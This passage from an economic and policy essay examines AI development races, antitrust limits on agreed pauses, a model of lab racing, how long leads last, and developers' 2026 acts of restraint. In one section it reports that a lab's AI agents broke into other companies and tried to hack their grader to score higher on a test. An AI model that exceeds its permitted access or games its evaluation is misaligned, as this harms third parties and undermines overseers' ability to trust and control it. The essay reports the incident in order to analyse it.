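Developers can therefore do quite a lot already. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. The main difficulty is with an agreed pause. To trust one another, developers would want clear commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating. But as Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, these measures would also prove in court that competitors had agreed to restrict output.

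Safety may not be an adequate defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case against a professional society that forbade engineers to bid against one another on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, which the court rejected as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a pause that followed failed tests, since AI catastrophes would mostly harm people outside the market. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

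He suggests several narrow changes. An existing law on joint research requires courts to apply the rule of reason, but it doesn't cover limits on output. Congress could extend it to temporary pauses that respond to specific dangers and are open to official review. It could also copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. Regulators could publish guidance more quickly, but that wouldn't stop private companies from suing. If a statute required developers to stop at certain danger thresholds, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, because developers would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with each other.

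AI companies have asked for much more. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, they approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The administration called this "moat-digging", meaning building a barrier against competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" but propose a way to structure safety talks. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrower exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

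Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought official guidance would help. One warned that industries have often used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Opposing an exemption doesn't require trusting the market, though. Another expert thought developers had already shown that their incentives don't protect the public, and wanted regulation in advance instead of an exemption.

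### How nuclear operators policed one another

American nuclear power shows that companies can hold one another to high standards without merging or forming a cartel. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), based on more than a hundred interviews, describes appalling safety practices before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. After the accident, the operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspected and graded their plants. It compared the plants in front of the operators' chief executives, which embarrassed the heads of badly run companies. The companies remained separate and still ran their own reactors.

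INPO worked alongside a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* emphasises that the accident also led to more regulation and tougher enforcement, before a Republican Congress targeted them in the 1990s. In 1987 the Commission closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing letter about its management, and the chief executive soon retired. INPO's criticism probably had more influence because the regulator had already shown that it would close a plant.

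AI developers are in a different position from nuclear operators. Most nuclear operators sold electricity in their own areas at regulated prices, so they lost no customers by teaching a neighbour to run a reactor more safely. AI developers compete for the same customers, and sharing what they know about safety can reveal how they train their models. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations could also bring every American operator into one system, while an American AI institute would have no authority over Chinese developers. Nuclear inspectors also had a fairly good idea of what a well-run reactor looks like, while AI experts still disagree about which safeguards work.

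The nuclear operators also kept cooperating because they feared that one bad plant could ruin them all. An AI catastrophe might likewise threaten every developer, but after a smaller accident, customers may move to a rival. The biggest difference is that no federal regulator can shut down a dangerous AI developer as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut down a plant. The draft SAFE AI Act would create a similar power.

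## How much being first matters

Whether liability and disclosure could keep competing developers careful depends largely on how much a lead is worth. In the earlier example of two labs, skipping a safety test raised a lab's chance of winning a prize of 100 by 20 percentage points. That gain was worth 20, too much for liability to outweigh. If customers could switch easily, the labs might split 60 of the prize whoever came first. Coming first would then add only 40, and skipping the test would gain a lab 8. That is more than its own loss of 5, but liability would be enough to deter it, because having to compensate its rival as well would raise its loss to 10.

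Similarly, disclosing that the leading model is unsafe can cost its developer a lot of business if customers are free to leave, but very little if they are not. People who think leads are short can therefore expect ordinary law and better information to solve most of the safety problem, while those who think a lead could decide the whole market have reason to want a rule that binds every developer.

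### The value of a month

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a numerical model of the contest in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can do the work of a machine-learning engineer and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each divide their computing power among customers, safety research and capability research, which makes AI more powerful. Safety research always gets 5%, and each lab chooses how much of the rest goes to capability research.

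Every stage of the takeoff carries some danger of a catastrophe in which all three labs would lose everything. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab knows more when it reaches each stage. In Gan's figures, one year of safety research cuts the danger of every later stage by about 64%. A slower lab also spends longer at each stage, which adds some danger, but usually less than the extra knowledge removes. If safety researchers learned nothing in the extra time, delay would only add danger, and no lab would want it.

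Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the danger that one more month of delay removes. V is the reduction in cumulative hazard H, where the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a V of 1% means that another month lowers H by 0.01. The first months of delay remove the most danger, so a lab keeps delaying until V falls to what Gan calls the hurdle, the level at which another month is no longer worthwhile.

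If one rule sets the pace for all the labs, a month of delay costs them only the monthly discount rate r, because their profits arrive later. The hurdle is then r. A lab that decides alone has a higher hurdle, for these reasons:

1. If there are N labs, its own delay removes only V/N of the danger.
2. The delay costs it r and also reduces its chance of winning the prize. The prize is a share π of everything the labs stand to gain, and each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. When the labs are level, a lost month lowers a lab's expected payoff by κ(N − 1)π/N.
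3. The lab therefore delays only if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives the hurdle, Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan sets r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, which makes the hurdle for three labs about 8.3% a month. Of that, 0.25 percentage points come from discounting, 0.5 from each lab counting only a third of the danger it adds, and 7.5 from the contest.

Being ahead raises a lab's chance of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. A lab one month ahead of two equally advanced rivals has a 35% chance instead of 33%, and a lab a year ahead has a 55% chance. Still, the extra chance from one month raises the lab's expected payoff by about 2.5%, ten times what it gains from receiving its profits a month earlier.

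| | Hurdle per month | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs race, but each counts all the danger it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Labs choose alone, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all labs | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

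The common rule in the last row almost stops capability research for years. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, the risk would fall only to 47%.

### Contest or shared danger?

Replacing the race with a common rule lowers the risk from 75% to 6%, a drop of 69 percentage points. Removing the contest alone lowers it to 12%, a drop of 63 points, or 91% of the total. But if each lab must first take into account all the danger it adds, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards lowers it by 27 points, or 39% of the total.

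The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger behaves as if every gain from speed were three times as large, including its better chance of the prize. Either force alone would produce a much slower race. The two orders give shares of 91% and 39%, which average 65%, and neither is the true share.

The second row of the table also supports the case for liability. Even with the contest in full force, making each lab pay for the danger it adds to the others would cut the risk by more than half, to 33%, though most people would still find that far too high. A court could not do this after a catastrophe, because in the model the labs would have nothing left to pay with. A government would have to charge them in advance, through a tax or compulsory insurance.

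### More labs, open research and one careful lab

With two labs instead of three, the hurdle falls to 5.0% and the risk to 53%. With four, the hurdle rises to 10.6%. The labs then put all the computing power they can into capability research, and the risk reaches 81%. These figures assume that the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on how many labs there are. If every new lab adds its own danger, adding labs can slow each one down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

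The contest would also end if every lab published its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would move all of them closer to danger, so each would take the full risk into account. The labs would choose the same pace as under a common rule, without being ordered to. In practice, a lab could publish late or keep some of its work private, and foreign rivals would read the findings too. Releasing a model for anyone to download reveals much less than Gan's argument requires. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases fully described the training data.

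If only one lab adopts the common rule's pace, its rivals reduce their capability research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The risk falls to 57%, and that drop is only about a quarter of what a rule for all labs would achieve. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September sets no limit on speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race.

Devoting more computing power to safety does help. If all three labs raised the share from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, even though they would respond by racing faster. Gan also modelled making safety research 25% more productive. That would reduce the risk to 63% if the labs kept the same speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66% and about a quarter of the reduction is lost.

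### Where the numbers come from

These percentages illustrate a scenario and are not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts about AI. Gan then assumed that racing labs would put half of their computing power into capability research, and chose the value of κ that produces this split. At that speed, a month of delay is worth 8.3%. Discounting and shared danger explain only 0.75% of that, so the rest must come from the contest.

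The contest therefore makes up a large share of the hurdle mostly because of the assumptions, as Gan acknowledges. Nobody has measured κ. If it were half as large, the risk in a race would be 49%, and if it were twice as large, 81%.

Labs might also race because they think the danger is smaller. If the risk at full speed is 25%, a month of delay is worth only 1.7%, and the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44%. At a 10% risk, a month is worth 0.63%, which is less than the 0.75% that discounting and shared danger already account for. The labs would then go at least as fast as Gan assumes even if they gained nothing by being first. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10%. Those estimates aren't about a takeoff at full speed, for which the risk should be higher, but an executive who believes them would have reason to hurry even without a contest. The speed of the race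 is therefore poor evidence of how much being first is worth.

Gan also fixes the share of computing power that goes to safety, so the model can't show whether competition makes labs devote less of it to safety. If the labs in the model could choose, they would move computing power from customers to safety, because serving customers earns them nothing, whereas real labs depend on revenue from customers.

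Most importantly for the argument about externalities, Gan leaves out everyone except the labs. The paper's "hazard externality" is the danger each lab imposes on the other two. The calculation omits both harm to the public, which is the usual concern, and the benefits the public would lose through delay. The common rule is therefore a joint-profit benchmark, and the socially optimal pace could be slower or faster. A government can't use the split between contest and shared danger to work out how much of the problem it would solve by making developers pay for harm to outsiders.

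### How long leads last now

The size of actual leads is easier to observe than κ. In late 2026 no company had a long lead in the models it sold. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on October 23 that Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place with 169 points, while Google had 166. Google had not been so close to the front since February, and a smaller model it released in early September had scored only 157. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November. By the time Hong (2026) published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, OpenAI's newest model had joined it at the top.

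Which developer leads also depends on the task. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the model set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found that Astra's successor led a broader test of professional work in November but was again weak at software engineering. If mathematicians and programmers prefer different models, developers have more than one market to win.

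Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the leaders. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared the best of them on December 3 with the first closed models on sale to reach the same scores. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Several earlier flagship models had also come out two to six months behind.

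The measured gap between the leading model and its rivals depends heavily on the test. On October 23, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Kimi was three points behind the leader on a well-known index. Four days later Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes the index, replaced it with a version that relies more on unpublished questions, and the gap grew to 12 points. *How far behind are open models?* found that, across 17 benchmarks, open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train a model on public questions, by accident or on purpose.

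In cybersecurity, where a lead could be especially dangerous, Mantell and Stewart put the gap at six to seven months. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, and six to ten months through most of 2025.

With Gan's value of κ, a lab three months ahead of two level rivals would have a 39% chance of winning the prize instead of 33%. But even a short lead can earn a lot of money. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, points out that many people keep paying for the best closed model because each new one can do more valuable tasks. Suppose being first brings a developer an extra $1 billion a month. The lead is worth $3 billion if rivals catch up in three months, and up to $120 billion if customers stay for ten years. If the developer could get this lead by skipping a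 safety test, but expected to pay $5 billion for the resulting harm, it would run the test in the first case and skip it in the second.

### Do customers stay?

Data from OpenRouter, a service that offers many developers' models, give some support to Doctorow's view that customers can switch chatbots very easily. Andrey Fradkin followed three model launches there in *Demand for LLMs* (2025). Use of each new model jumped and then settled within a few weeks. A new version of Claude drew users mainly from older versions of Claude. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly overtook the models that Fradkin compared it with, but use of those models did not noticeably fall. A successful launch can therefore create new uses for AI instead of taking customers from a rival.

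Fradkin also found that four popular apps each used several models. An app that already works with two suppliers can quickly move most of its business from one to the other. But people who choose OpenRouter probably care more than most about being able to switch. A hospital that has trained its staff on one company's system might take years to change.

Even technical users show signs of inertia. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that customers kept using older open-weight models after newer versions came out. A likely reason is that a company has to test a new model and adjust its software before relying on it. The data are a snapshot, so they can't show how long customers stay. Keeping an old version is also not the same as staying with one developer.

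Switching may also become harder. Choi and colleagues expect AI agents to learn a user's preferences and habits, which the user would lose by moving to another company. A law that let people take this history with them would make a lead less valuable, which could weaken the race without limiting anyone's research. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) also gives an economic reason for such rules, because the expected gains from AI depend partly on users being able to switch easily. Choi and colleagues also want to reduce first-mover advantages, but they warn that governments may have few ways to do so.

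### When AI speeds up AI research

In many industries, it is hard to stay ahead when the technology changes quickly. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), by Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek, draws on work by Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla, who said the first company's advantage depends on how quickly the technology and the market change. Suarez and Lanzolla thought a lasting advantage very unlikely when both change fast, as they do in AI.

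AI could be an exception, because a better model can help to build the next one. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) examines the risk that the market tips towards one company. As Choi and colleagues summarise one part of its argument, a lab with better internal models than its rivals will make faster progress on the next version, and may pull so far ahead that nobody can catch it. This worry has some empirical support, since METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to help from AI.

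But this kind of feedback does not by itself make a lead longer. Suppose two identical labs are three months apart, and each improves by 1 point a month until its models are good enough to help with research, and by 4 points a month afterwards. The leader speeds up first, and the follower speeds up just as much three months later. The leader stays three months ahead, although its lead in points grows from 3 to 12.

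To gain time as well, the leader needs something that the follower can't get by waiting, such as profits that buy more computing power. The follower has advantages too, since it can read what the leader publishes and may be able to use the leader's released models in its own research. The larger gap in points still matters, because it could make the leader's product much more valuable, or much more dangerous, during those three months.

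So far, the number of months by which open models lag behind closed ones has not clearly grown. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Mozilla put the lag at about 4.4 months, and its figures suggest that it is shrinking. The length of tasks that models can complete was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months.

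All these comparisons leave out private models. Raschka notes that a lab may have reached a given score with a private model long before it released one. Two developers that seem equally advanced to their customers could therefore be months apart in the models their own researchers use, and a feedback loop depends on those internal models.

### What would show that leads last

Better evidence would have to follow developers over several generations of models.

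| What to look at | If leads last | If leads are short |
|---|---|---|
| Lag on private tests | Grows in months from one generation to the next | Stays at a few months |
| Customers of a developer that falls behind | Leave and don't return | Return when its next model is better |
| The leader's prices | Stay high after rivals match its model | Fall once rivals match it |
| Models that labs use internally | Further apart than the ones on sale | About as far apart as the ones on sale |

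Google's recovery in October is evidence against long leads in technology, but the scores don't show whether any customers came back. Developers already have the prices and customer numbers that would help settle that.

Even good evidence of this kind would describe the market before the takeoff period that Gan's model covers. A developer that expects the first superintelligence to win everything may race even if past leads were brief, because its decision depends on what it believes about the next lead. The last row of the table is the most relevant to that belief and the hardest to fill in. METR has seen private evidence about the pace of research at Anthropic, but an evaluator would need similar access to several labs at once to find out whether a leader is pulling away.

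## What AI developers have done under competition

In 2026 the leading AI developers repeatedly had to choose between speed and caution with rivals close behind. Each position described so far implies something about what they should have done.

| Position | What developers should do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition makes AI safer | Take precautions early, which rivals then copy | Precautions come only after accidents, and rivals don't follow |
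| Developers don't pay for the harm they risk | Protect customers and neglect outsiders | Costly precautions that mainly protect outsiders |
| Buyers can't tell safe AI from unsafe AI | Improve the kinds of safety that people can see | Costly precautions that nobody outside could check |
| Racing to be first is the failure | Ask for common rules, but keep going until they exist | A developer slows down alone at a real cost |
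| Developers misjudge the risk | Slow down once they see convincing evidence of danger | They call the danger high and go on as before |
| Coordination would do more harm than competition | Agree on things that raise their own profits | Agreements that cost them money and protect outsiders |

One clear exception is enough to refute the claim that AI developers are in a strict race to the bottom, where none ever slows down unless its rivals do. The other positions are harder to test because they predict differences of degree, and nobody said in advance how large a difference would count as evidence.

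### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test and also broke into a second company, Modal Labs. Amodei writes that they attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded them. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

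Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the pause covered parts of the company's frontier development. OpenAI stopped this work without waiting for its rivals to do the same, which would not happen in a strict race to the bottom.

The pause is weaker evidence that developers take care to protect outsiders. The victims were companies that could find out who had attacked them and had lawyers to pursue a complaint. OpenAI also had its own reason to pause, because it needed to know what had gone wrong before it could trust its next models. It would have had less reason to pause after an attack that nobody could trace.

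It is also unclear how much time OpenAI gave up by pausing. On September 3, about six weeks after disclosing the attack, it released GPT-6 Astra, a large advance on its earlier models, though the paused work may not have included that model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

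*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking other companies. The executives may have believed the warnings but ignored them because acting on them would take too long in a race, or they may have misjudged the risk and thought the warnings were wrong. The report fits both explanations, and we would need to know the executives' reasons at the time to tell which is right.

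### Calls to slow down together

About a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees of several frontier developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,386 signatures. They wrote that every company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI research. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that this is a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to start one.

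The signatories work at these companies, so their account of the pressure deserves some weight. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now half wishes they were harder. But people at a fast-moving company have a reason to blame its speed on competitors. The signatories also risked fairly little, since OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement and Altman said OpenAI had helped with its wording.

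Mowshowitz reproduces a count of early signatures, in which about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. People who worry about AI are more likely to apply to Anthropic, so these figures don't mean that Anthropic faces the most pressure.

On September 12 Amodei published the first of his two essays on pacing. He had thought that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Two things changed his mind: AI was speeding up AI research, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He now thinks that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, and he proposed three steps:

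1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and take seriously how hard it would be to verify that everyone complied.

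Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, regardless of what its rivals did. That step also slows the company down the least. The other two depend on other companies and governments, as one would expect from a company that fears losing a race.

Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, reports that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within 24 hours. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*, reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also agreed, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had dissented two days earlier. Nvidia sells chips to all of these companies, so it could lose a lot of business in a slowdown.

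Either sincere fear or a wish for easier competition could explain the executives' agreement. Martin reports that AI shares fell after the essay, but this is poor evidence against the theory that the agreement works like a cartel. A cartel should make its members more valuable, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had yet gone public. The companies that supply them could lose from a slowdown even if it raised the labs' own profits.

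Altman also said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". A listed company has to satisfy shareholders who may want faster releases, so the delay could give OpenAI more freedom to be careful. But OpenAI still needed investors, and Basu writes that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at the same time.

These companies have strong financial reasons to keep going. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over the next five years. The labs will have to earn a profit on their share of that spending, and a lab that falls behind may not.

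### The White House accord

On September 29 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". Basu reports that the companies agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. According to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026), the auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and the companies will also try to stop their AI tools from hacking other systems.

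The accord is voluntary, so a company could ignore it without breaking the law. It sets no limit on speed and mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely. No Chinese developer signed it. Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The agreement doesn't look like the cartel that Adam Smith feared, because it restricts nobody's output and imposes no requirements on newcomers. The greater danger is regulatory capture that leads to weak rules or none. The companies give up little by promising to police themselves, and the promise could help them argue that Congress need not act. They had strong reason to offer something, since in a Reuters/Ipsos poll earlier that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development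 would be good.

The accord is also the best recent example of a race to the top. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access, and within 17 days its main rivals had agreed to outside evaluation too. But the practice spread through the White House, not because rivals had lost customers to Anthropic. Every company had also just seen OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face. Outside auditors may see far less than the evaluators Amodei had in mind, who would have employee-like access.

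### How a good practice might spread

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how he thinks the race to the top works and compares it with Smith's invisible hand. Many people have joined Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

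The mechanism is plausible, because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. It could also protect people who will never buy the product, since researchers may care about them. But Amodei deliberately coached new recruits on what to tell his rivals, whereas Smith's invisible hand produces benefits that people don't intend. The evidence is Amodei's own recollection, and he gives no list of practices or dates.

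Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other company about what recruits want. He also objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front for its example to count, so it encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that the race to the top works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

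### Anthropic's six-week delay

In the same essay, published on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had slowed down on its own by delaying pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models to safety-related work. They make up about 2% of its staff by the count Mowshowitz reproduces, but a larger share of the people who build its models.

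Anthropic's six-week delay is stronger evidence against a strict race to the bottom than OpenAI's pause, because no accident forced it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led its closest rival by three months, the delay could use up half of that lead.

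The delay gives the rest of the world much less time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates for the AI Futures Project that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so the model it starts in January can use what its researchers have learned since November. The benefit of the delay therefore depends mainly on what Anthropic does to improve security and alignment in those six weeks.

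Anthropic also introduced an experimental 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland modelled both waiting periods, as did Gould and Bostock (2026) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence).

| What is delayed | With a 14-day wait | With a longer wait |
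|---|---|---|
| AI that can fully automate AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60 to 90 days' wait) |
| AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days' wait) |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) |

A wait before every new model delays progress more than a single late start does, because each model arrives later and so starts helping to develop the next one later. Gould and Bostock find that even the longer wait would delay progress by much less than the year or two Amodei hopes for, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Their estimates agree fairly well with Lifland's, but both use the AI Futures Project's model of how AI will develop, so any mistakes in it could affect both.

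A much longer delay by Anthropic alone might not help much more. OpenAI's best model was about level with Anthropic's in November, so OpenAI could soon reach any capability that Anthropic delayed. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails. A company gives up far less by supporting guardrails than by delaying a model, and it is too early to say whether a rival will hold back one of its models.

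The delay may also have cost Anthropic less than Amodei suggests. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the news. This is weak evidence that investors rewarded the company for being careful, because a rise of 8% was not unusual for the shares. They had fallen below $83 the week before and had already recovered to about $91.50 before the announcement. Investors may also have liked Amodei's proposal for a law that would bind Anthropic's rivals.

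The rest of that proposal makes it harder to dismiss him as a businessman seeking protection from competition. He wants compulsory risk assessments and testing, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. But as Mowshowitz quotes him, he also opposes letting a developer escape liability just because it complied with safety legislation. A company that only wanted to keep out start-ups could have asked for the same tests and a limit on its own liability. OpenAI took the opposite position on liability when it supported the Illinois bill.

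### A race between paid volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people behave in a race with fixed rules. They recruited participants on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each participant ran an imaginary company that competed with one other company.

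In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. They earned 1 point each if both chose safe development and 2 each if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

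A winner who had chosen unsafe development could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had done so, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers faced no such risk, and one player's setback didn't harm the other.

The rules imply these average earnings, in points, for a game of nine rounds, the expected length. The last column shows what the volunteers did from the second round on.

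| Maximum risk | Each player, if both are always safe | Each player, if both are always unsafe | A player who is unsafe once, if the rival is always safe | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

In the first group, two players who always chose unsafe development did slightly better than two who never did, so unsafe play there was not a race to the bottom by the joint-profit benchmark. In the other two groups, constant unsafe play would cost both players most of their earnings, yet the volunteers still chose unsafe development more than half the time. They had a strong incentive to, because a single unsafe round is enough to beat a careful rival and take the whole prize, just as the smallest lead is enough to win in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

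Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found practically no difference. They also expected a player's taste for gambling, which they measured beforehand, to predict unsafe choices, but it did not. The group with a maximum risk of 10%, which they added later, chose unsafe development somewhat more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation.

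They then looked for patterns they had not predicted, and the strongest was that players copied each other. In the main analysis, a player's odds of making an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. Another analysis allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that analysis, the odds for a player who had just been safe were only about 1.3 times as high, and the increase was not quite statistically significant.

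Falling behind may make people reckless, as the paper's title claims, but the experiment's evidence for this is weaker. In one version of the main analysis, when both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of switching to unsafe development by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant, and in another version it was not significant. For players whose own last choice was unsafe, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe choices.

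Volunteers playing for £2 are a limited stand-in for companies. Like the volunteers, executives may respond to a rival's recklessness by copying it. But a company has lawyers, customers and regulators, and many people are involved in its decisions. The volunteers could see every choice their rival made, while AI developers hide much of their work. The volunteers also put nobody else in danger, so the experiment can't show how people act when their choices could harm outsiders.

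Copying can also support safety. Two players who start safe and then copy each other's last move will stay safe. In a simplified model of the game with only four strategies, Fernández Domingos and Han find that this is the only stable way to play when the maximum risk is 90%. A safety policy that let a developer relax its precautions whenever a rival did would work the same way, giving the rival a reason to stay careful. But one lapse, or a false report of one, could lead both companies to drop their precautions.

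### How to measure the effect of competition

Every pair in the experiment competed under the same rules, so Fernández Domingos and Han could not measure the effect of competition. To do so, they would have needed some volunteers to develop the technology alone, or to earn a reward that didn't depend on who was ahead. Earlier experiments on contests came closer to measuring this effect. According to the paper's review of them, people often take bigger risks when more of the reward goes to the winner, though few of these experiments involved a technology that becomes more dangerous as the race goes on.

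In 2026, too, the leading developers all had close rivals throughout the year, so nobody knows what they would have done without them. A monopolist could also have let its agents escape from a test, or ignored warnings from its staff. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a developer with no rivals tests its system on too many people. It is also impossible to separate the effect of competition on the year's acts of restraint from the effects of the Hugging Face attack, public alarm and the prospect of new laws.

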